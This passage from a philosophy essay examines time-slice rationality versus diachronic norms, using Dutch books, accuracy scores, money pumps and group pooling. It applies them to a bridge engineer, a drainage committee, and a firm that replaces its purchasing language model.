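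Even if Uniqueness is true, the time-slice theorist needs an account of evidence on which it stays stable while opinions fluctuate. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) argues that such an account is hard to find. If your evidence includes your beliefs, wild fluctuations in your beliefs are also fluctuations in your evidence, and each opinion may fit the evidence you have at the time. If your evidence is what you know, wild fluctuations can destroy your knowledge, and with it your evidence. If your evidence is only your present experience, it is too limited to support much. This objection is weaker against Frank, whose beliefs about the experiments presumably hold steady while his interpretations change. It is weaker still for an organisation that keeps files, because the files do not change when the members' opinions do.

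### Changing your mind once and changing it every day

Frank also differs from the Frankfurt physicists in how often he changes his mind. In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard compares two history enthusiasts who know the same things about the death of the aviator Amelia Earhart. Tom believes from 1 to 15 June that she died in a plane crash, then reconsiders and decides that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran switches between the two theories every day for the whole month. Tom seems thoughtful, and we would probably trust him less if he never reconsidered anything. Fran seems irrational, even though each time she changes her mind she does only what Tom did once.

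Woodard denies that Fran's problem is only practical. She imagines Anya, who earns $100 each time she sincerely changes her mind about a theoretical question. Anya may make a lot of money this way, but her opinions are getting worse.

Woodard's explanation is that Fran gains evidence about herself. After two weeks of reversals, Fran has good reason to expect another one tomorrow and to think that she is bad at judging this question. A person who believes she is unreliable about something should not hold a firm view on it, so Fran should suspend judgement. Woodard also proposes a norm that you should not believe something now if you expect to stop believing it later without gaining or losing any evidence about it. Tom's single reversal is too little evidence that he is unreliable, much as one wrong answer out of two is too little evidence to judge someone's knowledge of basketball.

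A time-slice theorist could use most of this explanation. Fran's track record is part of her present evidence, so the problem on 20 June is a mismatch between the attitudes she has that day. It matters little that the record is her own, since she should probably lose confidence in the same way if she learned that thirty equally good historians had split evenly over the same documents. The explanation also does not need Uniqueness.

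Woodard's account does not apply to fickle people who don't remember changing their minds. She says that someone who took a drug and forgot her earlier reversals would be unfortunate rather than irrational. Frequent changes can also be reasonable if the evidence is complicated and each reading turns up something new. The account also does not count a single unexplained switch between two permissible views as irrational, and this is the case on which the two sides disagree most sharply.

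### Reasoning takes time

Alvin Goldman has long argued that theories based only on the present cannot adequately account for memory. Kelly takes up the argument in *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016). On a historical theory, whether your belief is justified now can depend directly on how you came to hold it, while on a current time-slice theory it depends only on your present situation.

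Kelly's cases concern reasoning that takes several steps. Two diners each want to leave a 20% tip. The first has a bill of $15.50, works out that a tenth is $1.55, doubles it and gets $3.10. The second has a bill of $13.50, makes an arithmetic mistake and also gets $3.10. As they finish, both forget how much the bill was, and at that moment their minds are alike in every relevant way. Kelly thinks only the first diner is justified in believing that the tip should be $3.10.

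A time-slice theorist can reply that if both diners seem to remember having just worked out the answer, those apparent memories support it equally well. On this view, the second diner was careless a minute ago, but there is nothing wrong with how she is thinking now. This reply fits what Hedden says about forgetting, but it implies that the second diner's belief is justified even though it rests on a mistake, which many people will find hard to accept.

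Podgorski's main objection is that even if the attitudes you ought to have at each instant depend only on your mind at that instant, there may be other requirements that apply only to stretches of time. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves because it does not move at any single instant, and Podgorski thinks Hedden makes a similar mistake by leaving out these requirements. When a police officer shouts "Don't move!", for example, you can disobey only over a stretch of time. An internalist can accept requirements of this kind if they depend only on what your mind is like during that stretch.

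Podgorski thinks that diachronic requirements govern processes such as reasoning, in which earlier states have to cause later ones in the right way. Conditionalization concerns only the sequence of credences, so a person could satisfy it because a series of lightning strikes happened to give her the right ones. That would not satisfy a norm on reasoning. Podgorski's view also answers Hedden's complaint that mere psychological continuity with an earlier thinker gives her credences no authority over yours. On this view, this part of rationality assesses the causal links between mental states, which explains why those links matter and why weaker ones matter less.

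Podgorski supports this with a case about forming a belief. His friend Minnie lies for fun, so a promise from her is normally a reason to expect the opposite, but she is superstitious and always keeps promises made on the thirteenth. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to his party. He begins to form a belief about whether she will come, and forgets the date just as he finishes. By then, his evidence suggests that she will stay away. Podgorski thinks it is still rational for him to end up believing that she will come, because he was responding to the evidence he had while he was thinking.

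In a second case, Ann reads some evidence, reasons from it and reaches a conclusion. Beth begins the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning strikes her and she forgets everything. Elsewhere, lightning puts Carol's brain into exactly the state of someone halfway through the reasoning, and she finishes it. Beth's states before the lightning, followed by Carol's after it, form the same series of momentary states as Ann's, but only Ann formed a belief in response to evidence.

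Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds these cases unconvincing but concedes that the general challenge may justify requirements on reasoning. He would accept such requirements if they derive from synchronic ones, so that a way of reasoning is rational only to the extent that it tends to bring your attitudes into line with the norms that apply at each time. He could say that Minnie's friend reasoned well but ended up, through no fault of his own, with a belief that his evidence did not support.

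How large a concession this is depends again on Uniqueness. Suppose the evidence permits credences of both 0.6 and 0.75, and the bridge engineer moves between them from day to day. She breaks no synchronic norm, so a derived norm gives us no ground for criticising her, with one exception. If she uses 0.6 in the first half of a long calculation and 0.75 in the second, her conclusions will probably not fit together, which is a synchronic fault. A derived norm could therefore require her to keep her premises fixed until she has finished, whereas Conditionalization requires her to keep them fixed for ever.

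Podgorski extends the point about time in *Rational Delay*. People take time to respond to what they learn, so there is always a gap between getting a reason and having attitudes that fully reflect it. If rationality required your beliefs to match your evidence at every moment, everyone would be irrational during that gap, however well they were thinking. He argues that the obvious diachronic repairs fail as well. For example, a rule could allow a grace period of an hour, but that is too long for noticing a fire and too short for reading a survey, and new evidence may arrive before the hour is up. He concludes that the basic norms govern extended processes such as deliberation, not beliefs and intentions.

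A time-slice theorist might answer that the norm describes an ideal and that nobody should blame us for lagging a little behind it. That seems reasonable for a person who needs half a second to catch up, but it is less satisfying for a committee that receives a flood survey on the 3rd and next meets on the 24th. We don't normally call the committee irrational on the 10th. We ask whether three weeks was a reasonable time to take, given the survey's results, which is a question about how the committee conducts its business.

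### Filling in plans

Michael Bratman's work on intention emphasises that plans are usually incomplete when we make them. Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that a theory of rationality therefore needs at least one diachronic norm, which requires us to fill in the details of our partial plans.

Suppose a council decides in January to hold a public hearing in June, without choosing a hall. It does nothing wrong by lacking a hall on any particular day in January or February, because it can still find one later. But if it keeps putting off the choice, it will have nowhere to hold the hearing, and it is hard to identify the day on which it went wrong.

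Snedegar also explores a synchronic approach. One possibility is to look at the last day on which anybody can book a hall. If on that day the council still intends to hold the hearing, believes that it must book immediately and does not intend to, its attitudes clash. This works for plans with a deadline but badly for a plan to write a history of the town some day, since there may never be a last day for starting.

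The norm requires much less than loyalty to the past, because the council can satisfy it by cancelling the hearing. It resembles a norm to either finish a calculation or give it up. Similarly, a successor model that takes over a half-finished software project should work out the missing steps if it adopts the plan in its predecessor's notes, but the norm does not require it to adopt that plan.

### The story we want to tell

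Doody leaves open whether diachronic norms exist and asks why they would seem to exist if they didn't. He begins his answer with two game shows.

In the first example, box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher into one of the boxes, then choose a box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in box B. A moment later you come to prefer skiing and take box A, without the voucher. Each step made sense, although the sequence looks irrational. If p is your credence that you will switch to preferring skiing, you get the voucher with probability 1 − p if you put it in box B and p if you put it in box A. Box B was therefore a sensible choice as long as p was no more than 1/2.

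In the second show, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and you prefer the ranch. Everybody knows that the host rolled a die and put the ranch in box A if it came up six and in box B otherwise. You put the voucher in box B, learn that the die came up six, and take box A, which doesn't contain the voucher. You lose $50 in the same way, but nobody would call you irrational.

Doody thinks the difference is that in the first show you could have hidden what happened. If you had taken the beach holiday and the $50, the audience would have assumed that everything had gone to plan. In the second show the audience knows the odds, so whichever box you take, they can see that you lost a bet. People need others to cooperate with them, and nobody wants a partner who is unpredictable or loses bets. Over time, he suggests, we have come to want a flattering and plausible story about ourselves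 for its own sake, as we want sweet things whether or not they contain sugar. Someone who spoils the story for no good reason acts against something she wants at that moment, which is an ordinary synchronic mistake.

The explanation is ingenious, but the evidence supports only part of it. Doody cites psychological research suggesting that people care about appearing consistent, even in private, but this does not establish that the concern produces our verdicts on the game shows. A direct test would keep the sequence of choices fixed, vary only whether the player could have hidden the loss, and see whether people's judgements changed. The theory is also about choices, so it does not easily apply to Frank, who may keep his opinions to himself.

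Organisations have many reasons to look consistent. A planning department that reverses itself, for example, invites appeals and loses the trust of builders. But for an organisation, looking consistent is usually a means to something else, and its records are often public, which makes reversals harder to hide. Consistency may not even be the more flattering story, since a council with a newly elected majority may gain more credit by announcing that its predecessors got everything wrong. If Doody is right, the pressure to stand by old decisions should weaken when new members can blame the old ones, even though the evidence and the costs are the same.

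A language model may not care about its reputation. Doody allows that creatures that do not care about others, or that care only about money, can also seem irrational when they trade back and forth, but he thinks we should not fully trust our judgements about them. The same caution would apply to our judgements about a model. Training on human writing may make it sound like someone with a reputation to keep, but that does not show whether it wants one. If it does not, then on Doody's explanation its switching is not a mistake, and it seems like one because we are used to dealing with people. The reason for making the model consistent would then be the developer's, since the developer does have a reputation.

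### One file, two answers

Suppose a drainage committee advises the town council in March that an old culvert will survive a heavy flood, and in April that it won't. The committee has the same members and the same evidence, and nobody has offered a new argument.

In the other case, a developer trains a model twice on the same data by the same method, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The two runs produce different final weights. When asked about the culvert, one version thinks it will probably survive and the other thinks it probably won't.

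| View | The committee | The two model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slice view with Uniqueness | At least one piece of advice misjudged the file | At least one answer is a mistake, if the versions have the same evidence |
| Time-slice view with permissivism | There may be no mistake | There may be no mistake |
| Diachronic norm with permissivism | The reversal is a mistake, even if each piece of advice was permissible | There is no mistake in the difference, unless one version counts as a later stage of the other |
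| Norms on processes | It depends on how the committee got from one view to the other | No reasoning leads from one version to the other, so there is no change of mind to assess |

What the two sides disagree about in the committee's case depends on Uniqueness. If it is true, both can agree that something went wrong, and they differ only over whether the reversal was an additional mistake. If it is false, they disagree about whether anything went wrong at all. Even if Uniqueness is true of belief, it may not settle the matter, because a committee has to give advice. The one correct opinion may be imprecise, such as a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 that the culvert will fail, and both recommendations may then be reasonable responses to it. Both may also be reasonable if the committee is deciding whether to spend the money on the culvert or on a playground. A time-slice theorist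 can still object if the committee reverses itself every month, since by the autumn its members should see from the minutes that they are poor judges of the question.

Diachronic norms barely apply to the two model versions. Neither version remembers or developed from the other, so they are like two of the Frankfurt physicists. If the company releases one in May and replaces it with the other in August, users will see what looks like a change of mind, but no agent has changed its mind unless we count the product or the company as one. Only Uniqueness implies a fault here, and it would imply the same fault if the company had never released either version.

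Uniqueness implies that fault only if the versions have the same evidence, which is hard to establish. Even if both were trained on the same data, one may have retained an engineering report that left little trace in the other. The tester can reduce this problem by giving both versions the whole file with the question. If they still disagree, a defender of Uniqueness has to say that one of them weighs the file badly, or that both should have given a vaguer answer.

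Woodard's idea applies here with little change, although she writes about one person's successive opinions. Suppose the developer trains twenty versions with different seeds, and eleven predict that the culvert will survive while nine predict that it won't. The developer then has evidence that this way of training does not reliably settle the question, much as Fran's month of reversals is evidence that her deliberations do not settle how Earhart died, so it would be sensible to train the released version to express doubt. But if that version was given only the file, it has no such evidence about the other versions, so by Woodard's standard its firm answer need not be irrational.

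## Arguments from guaranteed loss and from accuracy

If the evidence permits several opinions, defenders of diachronic norms have to explain what is wrong with drifting from one to another. One answer is that a clever opponent can take money from anyone who drifts. Another is that people who drift should expect their beliefs to be less accurate than they could have been.

### The bookie and the bridge engineer

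A diachronic Dutch book is a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. David Lewis used one to argue for Conditionalization, and Hedden gives a numerical version that fits the bridge engineer. This time, her credence on Monday that Friday's inspection will find rust (E) is 0.5, and her credence that the bridge needs repair (H), given rust, is 0.75. Conditionalization therefore requires her to set her credence in H to 0.75 if the inspector finds rust. But she will set it to 0.65, and a bookie knows this.

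On Monday the bookie pays her a cent to take two bets. Bet 1 wins her $25 if there is rust and the bridge needs repair, loses her $75 if there is rust and it doesn't, and is called off if there is no rust. Bet 2 wins her $5 if there is rust and loses her $5 if there is none. Both bets are fair by her credences, so the cent makes the deal worth taking. For Bet 1, her credence is 0.375 in rust and repair and 0.125 in rust without repair, which gives an expected value of 0.375 × 25 − 0.125 × 75 = 0.

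If the inspector finds rust, the bookie returns on Friday and offers her another cent to take Bet 3, which loses her $35 if the bridge needs repair and wins her $65 if it doesn't. She accepts, because this bet is also fair at her new credence of 0.65 that the bridge needs repair (0.35 × 65 − 0.65 × 35 = 0).

| What turns out to be true | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total with the cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
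| Rust, and the bridge needs repair | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$4.98 |
| Rust, but no repair needed | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$4.98 |
| No rust | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$4.99 |

Bets 1 and 3 amount to buying and selling the same ticket, one that pays $100 if the bridge needs repair. On Monday she agrees to buy it for $75 if there is rust. If there is, she sells it back for $65 on Friday and loses $10 whether or not the bridge needs repair. Bet 2 splits that loss equally between the case with rust and the case without.

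Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a general formula for the size of the loss. It is the stake times her earlier credence in E times the gap between the credence she ought to have moved to and the one she does move to, which here is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 dollars. If she were going to overshoot to 0.85, the bookie would take the other side of each bet and win the same amount, so he must know in advance whether she will overshoot or undershoot.

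### Prisoners who share a purse

Hedden accepts the arithmetic but denies that it shows any irrationality, because he thinks the engineer's Monday and Friday stages are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both inform than if both keep quiet. Neither prisoner seems irrational to inform, and Hedden adds that the pair isn't irrational either.

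His comparison holds when we add figures. The table gives the expected change in the engineer's money, estimated on Monday before the inspection and on Friday after it finds rust.

| What the two stages do | Monday's estimate | Friday's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both decline | $0 | $0 |
| Only Monday accepts | +$0.01 | −$4.99 |
| Only Friday accepts | −$4.995 | +$0.01 |
| Both accept | −$4.985 | −$4.98 |

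Each stage does a cent better by accepting, whatever the other does, and each would rather that both declined than that both accepted.

But real prisoners serve separate sentences, while the engineer's two stages share the same money and presumably both want more of it. Hedden addresses a version of this worry in a footnote. He says that if you ought to care about your later self, your present preferences should already reflect that concern. He adds that the engineer loses money because her stages disagree about how to promote a shared interest, not because they are selfish.

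We can test this with a married couple with a joint account. The wife, whose credence in repair is 0.75, buys the ticket for $75. An hour later the husband, whose credence is 0.65, sells it for $65. They have lost $10, yet each made a sensible trade given what they believed, so sharing an account does not by itself make anyone irrational. But if they knew about each other's trades and kept making them all week, we would think them foolish, because they could agree on a price.

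The engineer's stages cannot do that. Monday's stage can leave instructions, but Friday's stage has nothing to offer in return because the Monday bets are already made. The shared purse gives the engineer a good reason on Monday to restrict her later choices, and by her estimate it would be worth paying almost $5 to do so. But if the rust is there on Friday, the shared purse gives her no reason to refuse Bet 3, because she would then expect refusing to leave her a cent worse off.

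Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that a sensible agent would see the trap coming and turn down the opening bets, though Briggs thinks that Brian Skyrms has answered them convincingly. The table shows one difficulty with their idea. If the bookie will offer Bet 3 on Friday whatever happens on Monday, refusing Bets 1 and 2 raises her expected loss slightly, from $4.985 to $4.995. Foresight helps only if refusing the early bets stops the bookie from offering Bet 3.

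Defenders of Dutch books usually say that the loss of money bears on rational belief because it is a symptom of an inconsistency in the person's attitudes. Hedden considers how this might work here: the engineer ought to accept Monday's deal, ought to accept Friday's, and ought not to accept both, and nobody can satisfy all three requirements. He rejects the third because he thinks the "ought" of rationality applies to decisions made at a particular instant and not to sequences of acts, which need the cooperation of later stages. A philosopher who thinks, as Podgorski does, that some requirements apply only to stretches of time has no reason to accept that restriction. So the Dutch book will persuade people who already think that requirements of rationality apply to sequences of acts, but it gives others little reason to think so.

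### A drug that makes you think you can fly

David Christensen, whose objection Briggs discusses, thinks the diachronic argument fails even if betting arguments work for credences held at one time. He says that believing something today and its opposite tomorrow is no more incoherent than one person believing it while another believes the opposite. In his view, opinions held at different times don't have to be consistent.

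He also gives an example of how such arguments can mislead us. The bets that guarantee a loss if you violate Conditionalization also guarantee one if you violate Reflection, the principle that you should defer to your later credences, and we know that Reflection is false as it stands. Suppose a drug, LSQ, makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, and you think it as likely as not that somebody will slip you some tonight. You now have no confidence that you can fly, with or without the drug, so you sell the bookie a ticket for a cent. It pays him $100 if you can fly, but is valid only if you get the drug. Once drugged, you gladly buy it back for $99. You also make a side bet that wins you $49.50 if you get the drug and loses you $49.50 if you don't. You lose about $49.50 either way, yet you did nothing wrong by suspecting that you might be drugged.

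Briggs agrees that this argument for Reflection fails but wants to keep the one for Conditionalization. Against Christensen, Briggs says that a person's earlier and later selves ought to fit together better than two strangers do, since inference and planning would otherwise be impossible. According to Briggs, the guaranteed loss comes from incoherence in the argument for Conditionalization, but from self-doubt in the argument for Reflection. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, whereas someone who believes that she has contradictory beliefs about the rain may be wrong about herself, but what she believes could be true.

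To tell the two apart, Briggs asks how the bets a person actually accepts would turn out in other possible situations, including ones in which she would have had different credences. If the bets together lose money in all of them, she is incoherent. If the inspector finds rust and the engineer ends up holding all three bets, they lose money in every situation in which there is rust. Briggs, following Lewis, assumes that the engineer cannot be mistaken about her evidence, so the situations without rust don't count.

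If nobody drugs you, you hold only the ticket deal and the side bet, and you lose $49.50. If you had been drugged, those two bets would have won you $49.50, because you can't fly and the ticket would have paid the bookie nothing. Since the two bets don't lose in every situation, you are merely doubting yourself, which is sensible if LSQ is around.

Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that a small change to the story undermines this test. Suppose you will also know tomorrow how confident you are that you can fly, as most people would. Your sober state of mind is then part of your evidence, so by the standard Briggs applied to the engineer, we must leave out the situations in which you took the drug. The bets lose in all the rest, so you count as incoherent. Mahtani's own example is a diner who suspects she will forget tonight's spaghetti. It is hard to see how noticing your own level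 of confidence could turn a reasonable suspicion into incoherence.

In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted this result, arguing that a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize and not merely happen to do it. Mahtani thinks this requirement is far too strong. Someone watching a chess game learns from a master that one of the players can force mate in two moves. She runs through the possibilities quickly and picks the right player, but she isn't quite certain that she reasoned correctly. She may have been hasty, but it would be odd to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two betting arguments either both succeed or both fail, and that they probably both fail.

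This seems right about the test, though there may be a better one. Even if Briggs were right, the reason Briggs gives for wanting coherence over time supports something weaker than Conditionalization. Briggs wants to stop people "adopting belief revision policies" that make no sense by their current lights, but a person adopts a policy at a particular time. Hedden could agree that the engineer would be irrational on Monday if she planned to end up with a credence of 0.65, since he already suggests a ban on being disposed to abandon one's credences. He would deny only that she is irrational on Friday for having that credence.

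### Accuracy in place of money

Philosophers who dislike basing claims about belief on betting have looked for an argument about accuracy instead. The usual measure is the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. For a credence of 0.75 that the bridge needs repair, the penalty is 0.25² = 0.0625 if it does and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it doesn't.

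Suppose the inspector has found rust. The penalty the engineer should expect for holding 0.75, or for holding 0.65, depends on which credences she uses to calculate it. The chance of repair given rust is 0.75 by Monday's credences, so holding 0.75 has an expected penalty of 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875.

| Credence in repair after the rust | Expected penalty by Monday's credences | Expected penalty by Friday's credences |
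|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.2375 |
| 0.65 | 0.1975 | 0.2275 |

The expected Brier score is better for 0.75 when calculated from Monday's credences and better for 0.65 when calculated from Friday's, in each case by 0.01, the square of the gap between them. This is because the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that the expected score calculated from any probability is best for that probability itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention a practical use of this property. If people are paid by their Brier score, those who want the most money do best to report their real credences.

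Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, used strict propriety to argue for Conditionalization. They proved that, under certain conditions, the plan to conditionalize always has the best expected accuracy. Before the inspection, for example, the engineer can compare plans for what to believe after each result. A plan to move to 0.65 on finding rust has an expected penalty 0.005 higher than a plan to move to 0.75, because the chance of rust is 0.5 and the expected penalty is 0.01 higher if there is rust. The reasoning starts from the same step as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*. If we look only at situations in which there is rust, weighting them by Monday's credences is the same, apart from a constant factor, as weighting them by Monday's credences conditional on rust. Those conditional credences are themselves probabilities, so by strict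 propriety they have the best expected accuracy when we use them to calculate the expectation.

An expected loss may not seem a serious fault, since a plan that looks worse beforehand can turn out better. Briggs and Pettigrew therefore argued for a stronger claim in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), that anyone who plans not to conditionalize could have been more accurate whatever happened. The engineer's numbers can illustrate how. Her total score is the score for her Monday credences in the three possibilities (rust and repair, rust without repair, no rust) plus, if there is rust, the score for her Friday credence in repair. Her actual credences are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5 on Monday, and 0.65 on Friday. We can compare these with credences of 0.353, 0.153 and 0.494 on Monday, and the Friday credence that Conditionalization then requires, which is 0.70 to two decimal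 places.

| What turns out to be true | Penalty for her actual package | Penalty for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rust, and the bridge needs repair | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| Rust, but no repair needed | 1.579 | 1.576 |
| No rust | 0.406 | 0.404 |

The alternative does better in every row, though by small margins. It moves her Monday credences towards 0.65 and her Friday credence towards 0.75, so the comparison shows a flaw in the combination of the two days' credences and does not single out Friday's as the mistake.

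These arguments are good if they are about planning. On Monday the engineer has both her credences and her plan for Friday, and if they don't match, she should expect another plan to do better. That is a failing at a single time, so a time-slice theorist can condemn it too. Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, stresses that Greaves and Wallace's argument and Lewis's Dutch book both concern plans, but his aim is to reconcile them with the view that a person can be rationally uncertain of what her evidence is.

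On Friday the engineer's credence is 0.65, so the right-hand column of the earlier table now applies to her. On accuracy grounds, she should stay there. Showing that she should return to 0.75 requires a further premise, that she ought to carry out the plan she made on Monday or judge by Monday's credences. That premise is itself a diachronic norm. The accuracy arguments must assume it to apply on Friday, and they do not support it.

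She may have ordinary reasons to reconsider. If she remembers her Monday opinion and thinks she was just as good a judge then, she should perhaps move halfway toward it, as she would toward a colleague's. And if three quarters of rusty bridges do need repair, 0.75 will receive a lower penalty over the years than 0.65, whatever she believed on Monday.

### Money pumps and gaps in preferences

The corresponding argument for preferences is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and in each case would pay a dollar for the one he prefers. He starts with computer C and $100. He pays a dollar for B, another for A and a third for C, so he ends up with computer C again but only $97. Alex's preferences form a loop at every moment, so we can explain his mistake without mentioning time.

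Gaps in preferences are more troublesome. The entry describes Kay, who is choosing between a beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. She thinks neither is better, but she doesn't think they are equally good either. If she did, she would prefer the holiday once it was a day longer. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, but ranks neither holiday above nor below the course.

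Call the seven-day holiday A, the six-day holiday A-minus and the course B. Kay has a booking for A. A friend offers her B in exchange, and she accepts, which is reasonable since she ranks neither above the other. The next day someone offers her A-minus for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She has lost a day at the beach and gained nothing in return.

Kay's preferences never change, unlike those of Fickle Frank or of people whose preferences reverse as a tempting reward gets closer. Nobody can be sure of exploiting her, because her preferences only allow each trade, whereas Alex's require it. She could just as reasonably have kept the holiday.

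Gaps like Kay's seem harmless in themselves, and banning them just to prevent the bad swaps would be drastic. AI safety researchers have proposed a gentler rule for artificial agents with incomplete preferences, under which an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Kay turned down A when she swapped it for the course, so under this rule she can't take A-minus later. She can keep the course or accept something else that she doesn't rank below A. The rule blocks the pump without requiring her to decide how much painting is worth in days at the beach.

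A time-slice theorist will object that the rule makes Kay's choice depend on something that should not matter. Suppose Kim has the same preferences as Kay, also has a place on the course, and is also offered A-minus, but never had a booking for A. The rule allows Kim to swap and forbids Kay, although they have the same options and want the same things. Neither of them can have holiday A, so it is odd that Kay's earlier booking for it should prevent her from taking A-minus.

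The rule's defenders could rewrite it to refer to what Kay now remembers turning down. That would satisfy Synchronicity but not Impartiality, Hedden's thesis that your own other stages have no special standing. If Kay's brother once turned down a seven-day holiday, that is no reason for Kay to refuse a six-day one, and Impartiality implies that her own past refusal is no reason either.

A better defence treats the rule as a policy rather than a basic requirement of rationality. Someone who cares how a whole series of trades turns out has a reason, before it starts, to adopt the rule or to build it into an agent that will trade for her. The rule has a drawback, though it seems acceptable for most purposes. After the first swap, an agent that follows the rule behaves as if it preferred the course to the shorter holiday. This partly closes the gap she wanted to leave open, and which option the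 agent ends up favouring depends on which offer came first.

### A firm that replaces its purchasing model

A firm can suffer both kinds of loss even if no person or software in it changes its views. Suppose a cable manufacturer uses a language model to buy copper and supplies, and in May replaces it with a successor from the same developer.

In April the old model gives credence 0.5 to a miners' strike in May, and 0.75 to a high copper price at the end of the year if the strike happens. A trader agrees to sell the firm a contract for $75,000 that pays $100,000 if the price is high. The sale goes through only if there is a strike. The trader also offers a side bet that wins the firm $5,000 if there is a strike and loses it $5,000 if there isn't. In May the firm switches models. If there is a strike, the new model gives credence 0.65 to a high price, and the firm uses that figure to sell the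 contract back to the trader for $65,000. These are the engineer's bets multiplied by a thousand, and the firm loses $5,000 whether or not the miners strike.

The firm loses the money, and neither model loses anything, whether or not the two versions count as one agent. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can offer a language model bets but cannot actually pay it, and that it might not care about money if we could. The engineer was one person losing her own money, so her defenders and critics could argue about whether the stage that lost was the stage that made the mistake. Here the old model is no longer involved by the time the loss becomes certain, and its successor made a trade that was fair by its own estimate.

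To be sure of his profit, the trader needs to know in April that the firm will change models before the strike is settled, and that the successor's figure will be below 0.75. He could plausibly know both, because developers announce retirement dates and, if the successor is already on sale, he can give it the same documents and check its figure. But if, for all he knows, the successor's figure might be 0.85, he may still make money but has no guarantee. Having sold the contract for $75,000, he might be able to buy it back only for $85,000, or he could hold his position and take his chances on the copper price. Hedden uses the term diachronic tragedy for losses that the person could have predicted, and Doody adds the wider term misfortune for sequences that turn out worse than an available alternative, foreseeable or not. An unpredictable change of model exposes the firm to misfortune, but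 only a predictable one can guarantee someone else a profit at its expense.

Showing the successor the April trades would not help much. The firm now owns a contract that the successor values at $65,000, so selling it for that price plus a small bonus is a good deal by the successor's estimate, as Bet 3 was for the engineer on Friday. The records would help if the successor treated the old model's 0.75 as the opinion of an equally good judge and moved to 0.70, which would reduce the trader's guaranteed profit to $2,500. But the firm has simpler remedies. It can keep the old model until its open contracts have run out, or have the successor value them all on the day of the change and stop trading any on which the two models disagree.

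The loss doesn't depend on the passage of time either. If the firm used both models at once in different departments, one department could buy the contract for $75,000 while the other sold it for $65,000 the same afternoon. Philosophers have constructed a similar group Dutch book against an imaginary Acme Corp. The firm loses money because it deals at two prices, which can happen when it replaces its model or when it asks two people for a price.

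The gap in preferences arises because the firm told its purchasing model that price and the supplier's safety record both matter, but not how much of one is worth how much of the other. In April the model swaps a reserved $98,000 shipment of insulation from a cheap supplier (A) for a $110,000 shipment from a supplier with a much better safety record (B). In May its successor, which has the same instructions and preferences, swaps that for a $100,000 shipment from the cheap supplier (A-minus). The firm has paid an extra $2,000 for nothing, although its instructions allowed both swaps.

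Here too a supplier can count on the loss only if he can predict what each model will do. Two models that each had an even chance of accepting such a swap would both accept only a quarter of the time. But software tends to choose in regular ways when it has no preference. If a model usually takes the most recent offer in such cases, a supplier who notices this can order his offers to his advantage.

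The rule against choosing anything worse than a rejected option would save the $2,000 if the successor had a record of the first shipment. Without one, the successor, like Kim, has information only about the reservation for B and the offer of A-minus, so it can't apply a rule about earlier refusals. The old model would be in the same position if the firm had kept it but started a new conversation, so the result depends on whether the firm kept a record and passed it on. An ordinary purchasing ledger may not be enough, because it usually leaves out what the firm turned down.

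Even with a full record, the rule is ambiguous. Read literally, it concerns options that the agent itself has turned down, but the old model gave up A, not its successor. The firm must either decide that the successor is the same agent or write the rule for the account, so that no model trading on it may accept an option worse than one that any earlier model gave up. The second way is easier, and it fits the rule's purpose, since the account is what loses the money. The firm still has to say whose ranking counts, because a successor with different priorities might rank A-minus above A.

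## Mathematical results on group beliefs over time

The cable manufacturer lost money because it changed models between two trades. A group can lose money in the same way even if its membership stays the same and nobody changes their mind without a reason. This can happen simply because the members disagree and the group uses an unsuitable rule to combine their opinions.

A pooling rule turns the members' credences into one group credence for each proposition. The simplest is linear pooling, which averages them. Pooling rules resemble the time-slice view in that they base the group's current credences on its members' current credences. Mathematicians and philosophers have asked whether a group that forms its opinions this way can also satisfy Conditionalization.

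### Acme's two gambles

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, imagine the board of Acme Corp, whose members have an equal say and all want to maximise the company's expected profit. Half of them think a planned anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half think the reverse. Everyone agrees the two outcomes are independent. Either factory would earn $10,000 if it succeeded and lose $11,000 if it failed. The board averages its members' credences, which gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success and an expected loss of $500, so it invests in neither.

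A stockbroker then offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the factories succeeds. The anvil bloc puts the chance that only the anvil factory succeeds at 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and the chance that only the balloon factory succeeds at 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the chance that exactly one succeeds is 5/9. The balloon bloc has the two figures reversed, so it also gets 5/9. Every member therefore values the bet at about $20,560, and the board buys it.

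A year later the anvil factory has failed, so the first bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker now offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if balloons fail. The balloon bloc opposes it and the anvil bloc supports it. Their average credence that balloons will fail is 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, so the board buys it. Acme has now paid $38,000 for the two bets and will get back $37,000 whether or not balloons succeed.

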